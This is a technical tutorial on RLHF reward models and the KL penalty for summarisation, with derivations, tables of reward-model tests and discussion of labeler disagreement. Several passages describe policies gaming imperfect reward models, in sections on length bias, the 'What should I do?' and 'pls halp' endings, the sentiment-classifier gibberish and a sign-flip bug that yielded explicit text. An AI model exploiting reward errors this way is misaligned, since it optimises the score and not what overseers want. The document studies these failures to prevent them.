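Four summaries with scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.5 have softmax probabilities of 52%, 23%, 16% and 9%. If the labeler chooses the first, the loss is 0.66, compared with 1.39 (ln 4) for a model that scores all four equally. The update raises the chosen summary's score with a gradient of magnitude 0.48 and lowers the other three with gradients that add up to the same amount. These are proportional to the summaries' probabilities, so the second-highest score falls most.

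The softmax assumes that the odds between two summaries don't depend on what else the labeler sees, which is false when some summaries are near-copies. Suppose labelers split evenly between summaries A and B, and then see B beside three near-copies of A. The half who prefer B will still choose it, but four equal scores would give it a probability of only 25%. To fit their choices, training has to put B's score ln 3 (about 1.1) above A's, even though labelers prefer neither summary overall. A policy's samples for a single post can be very similar, so this problem is realistic when labelers choose among four summaries. It doesn't arise when they compare two at a time.

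Ouyang and colleagues collected full rankings. Their labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. The loss for a ranking is the average of the pairwise loss over all its pairs:

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × Σ log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt the same weight, however many responses the labeler ranked.

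At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so a single pass could use it for eight separate updates. These pairs also contain much of the same information, since they come from one person's reading of one prompt. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, so that they contributed to one update. Accuracy and log loss on held-out data then improved substantially. This also took less computation, because the network scored each of the nine responses once instead of running again for each of the 36 pairs.

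### The training recipe

Stiennon and colleagues made their reward model from a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer, or "head". The network produces an internal vector for a post and summary (4,096 numbers in the 6.7-billion-parameter version), and the head computes a weighted sum of those numbers, which is the score. The head's weights began as small random numbers, with variance 1/(d + 1) for a vector of length d, so that adding thousands of terms would not produce huge initial scores.

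The team trained all the reward model's weights for one epoch, a single pass through the comparisons, in batches of 64. The 64,832 comparisons gave about a thousand updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell along a cosine curve. The team tried at least seven starting values and chose 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger one.

The team also repeated the training with 3 to 10 random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and kept the reward model that did best on validation data. The seed determined the head's starting weights and the order of the comparisons, and both affected the result. Because the model was selected on validation data, its validation score slightly overstates its performance. The team set aside 1,913 posts for such choices and excluded them from the evaluations in the paper.

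Ziegler and colleagues used a similar recipe a year earlier, with batches of 32. Each time new labels arrived, they attached a new, randomly initialised head to the pretrained model and trained on all the labels collected so far. They trained for only one epoch to avoid overfitting to a small number of human labels. Overfitting is a serious risk with the pairwise loss because, with one label per pair, the data show no disagreement. A network that memorised the labels could reduce its loss towards zero by widening the reward gap in every pair without limit. It would then assign a probability near 1 to one summary even in pairs where labelers split 60 to 40.

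#### Why the policy has its own weights

The policy and the reward model start from the same or closely related networks, so a single network could be trained with two heads, one to write summaries and one to score them. Ziegler and colleagues expected this to save computation, since one pass through the network would serve both purposes. They also expected that training the network to write might improve its scoring, and that a reward model that improved with the policy might be harder for the policy to exploit.

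Several attempts to train the reward model and policy as a single network failed because of an imbalance in the data. The team had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but trained the policy on 2 million episodes, each consisting of one post and one generated summary. If the network used each label only once, the policy updates would overwhelm what it had learned about scoring. To match the 2 million episodes one for one, it would have to reuse each label about 33 times, which causes overfitting. Stiennon and colleagues also kept the networks separate.

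### Preferences that a single score cannot represent

The Bradley-Terry assumption can be tested against data. If 73% of labelers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the reward gap is 0.99 for each pair. The gaps add up to about 2, so under the assumption 88% should prefer A to C.

Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions under which such predictions would be correct. Every summary has a fixed true score. Each labeler adds a personal bias to each summary's score and chooses the summary with the higher total. Across labelers, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. If the distribution is Gaussian instead, this becomes the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which the probability of choosing the better summary still rises smoothly with the gap between the true scores. The exact shape of the curve therefore matters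 little. The assumptions of one true score and one common spread are more doubtful, and three cases show how they can fail.

#### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose summary A covers the most, B is the most accurate and C is the shortest. One labeler ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, but by two votes to one the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model gives each summary a single score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either summary winning in every pair.

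This problem is hard to detect from the loss, because equal scores give a loss of 0.69 per comparison, while a model that could predict the true two-thirds majorities would give 0.64. Sun and colleagues report that Munos and colleagues (2023) raised this objection and added that the policy with the highest Elo-style score is not necessarily the one that people prefer in direct comparisons.

The published agreement rates don't show how often preferences between summaries form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The 2020 labelers shared a list of qualities in rough order of importance, which probably made their priorities more alike and circles rarer. Rankings like those for InstructGPT are less informative, because a single person's ranking cannot contain a circle, and circles would appear only if several people ranked the same responses.

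#### Two groups with opposite tastes

If half the labelers strongly prefer long summaries and half strongly prefer short ones, the pooled choices split evenly and the best-fitting reward gap is zero. The gap is also zero for two summaries that everyone finds equally good. In the wedding example, where seven labelers split four to three, the best-fitting gap would be ln(4/3), or 0.29, whether the labelers were uncertain or firmly disagreed with each other.

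Pooling labelers' choices can also favour the wrong summary. Suppose 60% of labelers value A 2 points above B, and 40% value B 5 points above A. On average, B is ahead by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 points. But a strong preference produces only slightly more consistent choices than a moderate one. Labelers who prefer A choose it 88% of the time, and those who prefer B choose it 99% of the time, so A wins 53% of all comparisons. The fitted reward is therefore 0.12 higher for A, and a policy trained on it would learn to write summaries like A for everyone.

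This example assumes that gaps measure how much each person cares and that they can be compared between people, which is debatable. Still, the loss discards any information labelers gave about the strength of their preferences. Labelers in 2020 answered on a nine-point confidence scale, but the training loss used only the direction of each answer. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

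#### Pairs on which everyone agrees

If a share p of labellers prefer summary A to summary B, the reward gap that minimises the loss is ln(p/(1 − p)). This gap is 4.6 for a 99% majority, 6.9 for 99.9%, and infinite if everyone agrees. Labellers might all prefer a summary about the right woman to one that swaps two people's names, yet the difference in quality is surely finite.

Estimates of the reward gap between two responses become unreliable well before labelers are unanimous. Sun and colleagues show that an error in the predicted probability p produces an error in the gap roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 when labelers are evenly split and 101 when 99% prefer the same response. They conclude that labelers should compare responses of fairly similar quality, although people also find those comparisons hardest.

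Azar, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, focus on how unanimous choices affect the trained policy. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper's target is direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A formula from Ziegler and colleagues implies that, under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two summaries by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If the gap is infinite, the policy never writes the rejected summary, whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer affects that pair.

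Using a separate reward model gives some protection against unbounded reward gaps. A network trained for one epoch produces finite gaps, even for pairs on which everyone agrees, so the KL penalty can still counteract them. This protection comes from stopping early and sharing weights across texts. The loss always decreases as the gap in favour of the preferred summary widens, so training for longer weakens the protection.

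### Replies and alternatives

These objections have not displaced the standard loss. A 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical review of the same name), still presents the Bradley-Terry reward model as the canonical one. The usual defence is that the model's assumption only has to be good enough to train on. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes this view, describing the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". It adds that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

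Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not predict accurate probabilities. This is correct for best-of-N, since any transformation that preserves the order leaves the same summary at the top. It is less convincing for a policy trained with a KL penalty, which trades reward against divergence. Compressing the high scores would preserve the order but remove most of the extra reward for moving from a good summary to an excellent one.

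An alternative to the Bradley-Terry model labels the preferred response in each pair a winner and the other a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers one at a time, and uses the classifier's logit as the reward. Tests of this method covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of chatbot conversations. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with a controlled error rate between 5% and 38%. The tests measured how much response quality improved when each trained reward model chose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

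Labelers and researchers disagreed on about 27% of the summary comparisons in 2020, so the noisier conditions are probably the relevant ones. But the simulated labelers' error rate followed the logistic curve, as Bradley and Terry assumed, so the experiment shows that a classifier can do better even when that assumption holds. It does not test cyclic preferences or groups of labelers with opposed preferences. The networks and decision trees were also small models trained on fixed features from a language model, whereas the summarisation projects trained the whole network. The result is a good reason to try the classifier on summaries, but not enough evidence to replace the pairwise loss there.

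The same researchers also compared responses to different prompts, which in principle would determine the function f that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. This improved the reward models in their simulations, most of all when the two responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. For summaries, however, a labeler would have to read two posts and decide which summary serves its own post better. Simulated labels take no extra work to produce, but a person would need about twice the reading time to answer a question that is harder to define.

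The reward model can also output a probability distribution instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops such a model and proves that Bradley-Terry is a special case of it under particular assumptions about the distribution. A distribution could in principle distinguish a summary that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the labelers love and half dislike, even if both have the same average score. To learn that difference, the model would need data that reveal it, such as several labels on the same pair or a record of who gave each label. PPO would still need a single number to maximise, so the developers would have to decide how to weigh the two groups.

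## Testing the reward model before using it

Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than testing the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy. A policy trained on a faulty reward model learns its faults, and testing the reward model first can reveal them before that compute is used.

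The basic measure is held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the summary the labeler preferred, on posts not used in training.

### What to compare the accuracy with

Guessing would give 50%, and no reward model can reach 100%, because labelers disagree about many pairs. A good reward model can exceed the obvious target, which is the rate at which two labelers agree with each other. In the wedding example, four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the other, so two of the seven picked at random agree only 43% of the time. A reward model that scores the broader summary higher agrees with four of the seven, or 57%. Its rate is higher because a model that has learned the majority view adds no noise to the comparison, whereas two labelers both do.

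Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement rates on pairs of summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time, and the majority vote of a group of labelers agreed with a labeler 74.4% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the reward model's lead over a single labeler is within sampling error. The reward model agreed with the researchers about as often as the labelers did (78.0% against 77.7%).

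The agreement rate still limits accuracy. If the same share p of labelers favours the majority choice in every pair, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.686, which gives p = 0.805, so a perfect model would score 80.5%. At the other extreme, if labelers were unanimous on 37% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree 68.6% of the time, but no model could score above 68.6%. Real pairs fall somewhere between. The 74.4% comes from a vote of a few labelers, which only approximates the majority of all labelers, so it suggests a ceiling in the high seventies.

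The rates are comparable only if they all come from the same pairs. Comparing the 68.6% with accuracy on the team's validation set, which contained only confident labels, would make the reward model look better than it is.

### More comparisons or a bigger network

To see how data and model size affect accuracy, the team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of validation accuracy, and each doubling of the model size added about 1.8, roughly the same gain as tripling the data. These gains must shrink as accuracy approaches the ceiling set by disagreement among labellers.

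The experiment varied the number of labels but not their quality, which later results suggest can matter more than model size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Larger models generally did better when the researchers trained them the same way. But the highest score, 84.1, went to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, ahead of several with 70 billion. A second pass through the comparisons also sometimes helped, contrary to the one-epoch rule of 2019 and 2020. Eight of the researchers' eighteen best models had trained for two epochs.

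### Tests with a known answer

Because an average can hide a consistent mistake, Stiennon and colleagues built pairs of summaries in which one was worse in a known way. They then counted how often each reward model scored the better summary higher.

| Intended to be better | Intended to be worse | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
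| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Post's title | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

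The reversed-roles result is the most encouraging. Swapping who did what to whom leaves most of the words in place, so ROUGE and maximum likelihood miss this kind of error. The larger reward model detected it 97% of the time. Both models also picked the right title almost every time, even against titles from the same forum, so their scores depended on more than the general subject.

The team added "What should I do?" only to summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the question makes the summary worse. The smaller model nevertheless scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Many of the training posts ask for advice, so the model had probably learned that a closing question is a sign of a good summary. A policy can exploit this kind of error in every summary it writes. When the team optimised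 a policy too hard against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, most of the samples they printed ended with a plea such as "pls halp".

The larger model largely avoided that error but did much worse on the repeated title, which it rejected only 58% of the time. It was also less likely than the smaller model to score a reference summary above three random sentences. Some references are poor, so a perfect score isn't the goal in that test. Held-out accuracy alone would not have shown either regression, because the larger model scored higher on it.

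### Bias towards length

In a subtler test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers chose between the two versions without knowing which had been edited. Small edits could change the reward model's score substantially. Replacing "pining after a guy" with "pining after my ex" raised it by 0.69, which corresponds to two-to-one odds that the edited version is preferred.

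The paper gives slightly different results for this test in its main text and its appendix. The appendix figures are as follows.

| Effect of the edit on length | Labelers chose the edit | 1.3B reward model scored it higher | 6.7B reward model scored it higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

Over all edits, the larger reward model looks almost as good as a person. But only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, and on those it trailed the labelers by 10 points, or by nearly 14 according to the main text (62.6% against 76.4%). Labelers also accepted edits more often when they added words, which is reasonable if the added words cover something important from the post. The reward model's preference for length is therefore a bias only to the extent that labelers don't share it.

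Ordinary comparisons show the same bias on a smaller scale. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. This 3.4-point gap matters because reinforcement learning applies the bias to every summary, and adding words is one of the easiest changes for a policy to make. The 2020 policies wrote longer summaries than the references, so the team had to control for length when judging them.

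A larger reward model may reduce the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe. The policy tended to gain reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but its answer length was much more stable with the largest. In the 2020 test, however, a reward model five times larger scored only 2.4 points higher on the shortening edits.

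### Accuracy on the trained policy's own summaries

Most of these tests use summaries written by people or supervised models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's summaries, so it has to rank several summaries of the same post that are often all fairly good.

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often each method picked the same summary as a labeler, and the table shows their results. The same model wrote both summaries in each pair, so no method could do well merely by favouring the better model's summaries.

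| Method of choosing | 1.3B supervised model | 6.7B supervised model | 6.7B trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of several labelers | 74.4% | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Higher ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Higher log probability (6.7B supervised model) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
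| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

On the trained policy's summaries, the larger reward model's agreement fell to 62%. Log probability did slightly worse than chance, and neither it nor ROUGE could guide the policy any further. Choosing the longer summary worked better than both.

Labelers also agreed with one another less on these summaries, so the reward model's drop does not by itself mean that it had stopped working. In both the first and last columns, it did about as well as another labeler. That comparison is imprecise, though, because the 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points. The smaller reward model's result is less reassuring, since it was only 1.6 points better than choosing the longer summary.

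The length rule is a useful check on other datasets too. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of news comparisons although it had trained only on Reddit posts, and two labelers agreed 66.9% of the time. This looks like excellent transfer until one sees that choosing the longer news summary gave 62.4%. (The paper's main text gives that same 62.4% for the smaller reward model, but the appendix gives 64.8%.)

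Collecting more comparisons of supervised summaries won't necessarily improve accuracy on the policy's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. If a network cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, training finds the best compromise for the summaries in its data. Once the policy writes different summaries, another compromise would be better, and even unlimited data of the old kind will not find it. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons but give each one the weight

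w = [π(A|x) × π(B|x)] / [π_SFT(A|x) × π_SFT(B|x)]

where A and B are the two summaries. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write then count for more. The method needs no new labels, and they report better policies than standard PPO on the TL;DR task. But their bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights become more extreme as the policy moves away. At 19 nats from the supervised model, a few old comparisons would dominate and most would count for almost nothing. New comparisons of the policy's own summaries are the safer choice at that distance.

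### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

In the 2020 experiments, the policy and reward model were always the same size, so the more accurate reward model was also paired with the more capable policy. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. Later researchers have separated the effects of reward model accuracy and policy capability, mostly using chatbots and another model's judgments instead of human ones.

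A reward model's accuracy predicts its performance well when it only selects among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' scores on the researchers' own benchmark, where most questions involve picking the one good answer out of four.

The results differed for reinforcement learning, when the same researchers trained one policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they came from a different branch of the model family. Quality also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts than the policy. Stiennon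 and colleagues' design avoids the model family mismatch, since the reward model and policy both start from the supervised model.

Other results also count against choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the largest reward model gave the best chat results, but a higher score on RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' test, did not always mean a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality among the top reward models.

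#### Scores that are too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy also learns from the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for one prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, they provide little signal for favouring one output over another. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

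In the main experiment, an existing reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human judgment. The researchers trained five reward models on its choices, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy they meant to train from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, so that it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each model. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did.

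After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is easy to misread because it describes early training and rests on a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Razin and colleagues found that true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when they trained for longer on an imperfect reward model. More accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence, which helps considerably when the policy must stay near the supervised model.

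The experiment further supports collecting comparisons from the current policy. The reward model trained entirely on such comparisons ranked the policy's outputs correctly 66.0% of the time, against 58.7% for the one trained entirely on other models' outputs. On those other models' outputs, the first reward model was correct 63.0% of the time and the second 76.2%. Testing only on the other models' outputs would therefore have led to choosing the reward model that was less accurate on the policy's outputs.

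#### Errors that do little harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that the effect of a reward model's mistake depends on which outputs it involves. If two poor summaries both score below the policy's current average, training makes both less probable, so their relative ranking hardly matters. Some mistakes can even speed up learning. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre output than the best one, and it kept favouring the mediocre output for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, the policy learned to write the best one without this delay.

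One proposed accuracy measure does not penalise a wrong ranking when the rejected outputs all score below the policy's average. It was tested with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Developers cannot yet use any accuracy measure to reliably predict which of several decent reward models will train the best policy.

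For summarisation, accuracy is best used to reject bad reward models. If a reward model ranks the policy's summaries no better than length does, the policy will learn little from it beyond length. When two reward models are both good, a two-point lead in accuracy is a weak reason to prefer one, and a short trial run with each would be better evidence.

### Checks before optimisation starts

- On held-out posts, the reward model agrees with labelers about as often as they agree with one another on the same pairs, and clearly more often than ROUGE or a rule that picks the longer summary.
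- It also passes that test on pairs written by the model about to undergo training, and again on the newest policy's pairs before each later round. With 400 fresh labels, the standard error is about 2.5 points.
- It rejects summaries with reversed roles nearly every time, and it does not reward repeated text or a stock closing question.
- On edits that shorten a summary, it chooses the improved version nearly as often as people do.
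- Its scores for several summaries of one post by the starting policy differ enough to guide training.
- It starts from the same supervised model as the policy and has learned from the same kind of posts.
- Labelers prefer the highest-scoring of 16 supervised summaries to one picked at random.

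## Setting the KL penalty

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the supervised model. If β is too large, the policy hardly improves on the supervised model, and if it is too small, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

For a single text x, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_SFT)

where E is the average over the summaries y that the policy writes. Training on many posts maximises the average of J across posts. The derivation below treats one post at a time and leaves x out of the notation.

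### The policy that maximises the objective

Written as sums over every possible summary, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_SFT(y)]

The reward r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Let Z be their actual sum, Σ π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β). Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

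π*(y) = π_SFT(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and replacing the denominator with Z π*(y) gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which occurs when π = π*. The best policy's probability for each summary is therefore the supervised model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

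Nobody can calculate Z for real summaries, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ sequences of 48 tokens. PPO moves the policy towards π* in small steps and may stop well short. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall on a simpler task, in which the policy continued passages from books and a known formula rewarded positive sentiment. They estimated the best possible reward at a given KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million episodes, the number they also used for summaries, the rewards of PPO's policies were clearly below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

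### An example with three summaries

Suppose the supervised model can write only three summaries of a post. It writes A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from supervised model (nats) |
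|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As β falls to 0, the policy puts all its probability on C, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The limit is always the negative log of the supervised model's probability for the highest-scoring summary. For a real summary, the limit can be much larger. If the supervised model gave each token of a 40-token summary a probability of one half, the limit would be about 28 nats.

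Z cancels when one compares two summaries, which leaves

ln[π*(C)/π*(B)] = ln[π_SFT(C)/π_SFT(B)] + [r(C) − r(B)]/β

C and B are equally probable when the two terms on the right cancel, at β = 1/ln 3, or 0.91. Above that value, the optimal policy favours B, which the supervised model writes more often. Below it, the policy favours C, which has the higher reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this formula to predict a similar switch in a simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the simulation showed one between 0.15 and 0.10.

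The formula also shows how the penalty affects factual errors. In the earlier example, "sister" had a probability of 70% and the false "brother" 30%. If the reward model scores the two versions equally, the best policy keeps this 70:30 ratio whatever the value of β. To push "brother" below 1%, the odds in favour of "sister" must rise by a factor of about 42. This requires the true version to score 3.7 points higher at β = 1, but only 0.19 points higher at β = 0.05, a lead that corresponds to only 55% of labelers preferring the true version.

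A small β can therefore make the policy almost always follow a weak preference in the reward model. This is useful when the preference is for accuracy. But if the reward model mistakenly gives an extra 0.19 points for a stock closing question, the policy's odds of writing one also rise 42-fold.

### What the penalty is for

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, which helps the policy explore during training, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model has seen. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates these two effects:

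−KL(π‖π_SFT) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_SFT(y)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many summaries. The other term is the average log probability that the supervised model assigns to the policy's summaries, which is high when the supervised model would be likely to produce them too.

Ziegler and colleagues used the book passages to test training without the penalty. The reward was the log odds that a text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy produced the same string for three different passages, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, the output varied a little more but was still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly" repeated across passages. Both policies scored about +8, which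 means the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

Variety alone was therefore not enough to keep the text readable, because meaningless strings far outnumber meaningful ones and a policy can have high entropy while writing only nonsense. The log-probability term ties the policy to ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this term in their style tasks, where they asked labelers to judge only the style and used the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant.

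#### A bug that reversed the reward

In the same project, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole penalised reward, so that the second restored the penalty's correct sign. The policy then minimised the reward model's score while staying close to natural language.

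The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler the power to halt a run, like the cord any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

The text was fluent, so the KL penalty had worked. The penalty keeps the policy's language close to the starting model's, but it does not affect whether better summaries receive higher rewards. Fluent samples are therefore poor evidence that training is going well.

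#### How much variety matters for summaries

Someone reading one summary of a post gets no direct benefit from the other summaries the policy might have written. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had each model choose the most probable token at every step, which removes this variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) consider this objection in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They reply that a model that keeps a full distribution can show how uncertain it is, and that the single most probable output is often poor, at least in translation.

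The stronger argument for variety in summarisation is that the policy can learn only from summaries it writes, so if it settles on one phrasing early in training, it may never try a better one. For the finished summariser, though, the more important reason for the penalty is to keep the policy writing summaries that the reward model can score reliably.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring summary, or splits it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and unlimited exploration, because any probability given to a slightly worse summary lowers the average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the KL penalty only counteracts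 this tendency, so it needs careful tuning.

Korbak and colleagues prefer to interpret the objective as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior distribution on evidence. The supervised model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each summary, and π* is the posterior.

In the three-summary example, subtracting 2 from every reward gives A, B and C scores of −2, −1 and 0 without changing the optimum. Then e^r lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of accepting a summary, which is 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C. If we draw 1,000 summaries from the supervised model and accept each with its probability, on average we accept about 81 of the 600 copies of A, 110 of the 300 copies of B, and all 100 copies of C. The accepted summaries are 28% A, 38% B and 34% C, the same proportions as the best policy at β = 1.

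Under this interpretation, training can fail because the reward model is wrong, which makes the posterior the wrong target, or because PPO does not get close to the posterior. More training helps only with the second problem.

The Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty offers little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward is a logit, β = 1 would seem the natural choice, since the update would then multiply the policy's odds of writing one summary rather than another by the odds that a labeler prefers it. At β = 0.05, the update raises the labeler's odds to the 20th power first, so a 73% preference multiplies the policy's odds by nearly 500 million. Bayes' rule gives no reason to count one piece of evidence twenty times. Developers do so because they want a policy that writes the better summary nearly every time, not one that reproduces the labelers' disagreements.

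### Why the order of the two distributions matters

The penalty averages over summaries from the policy, so it depends mainly on the probability the supervised model gives to what the policy writes. Suppose half of the policy's summaries are of a kind to which the supervised model gives a probability of one in a billion. The policy's divergence from the supervised model is then 9.7 nats. If instead the supervised model has two equally common ways of summarising a post and the policy drops one completely, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

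Putting the distributions in the other order, KL(π_SFT‖π), reverses the penalties. The strange text would give a penalty of 0.69 nats, while dropping one of the two styles would make the penalty infinite. The usual order therefore helps keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but it does much less to preserve variety.

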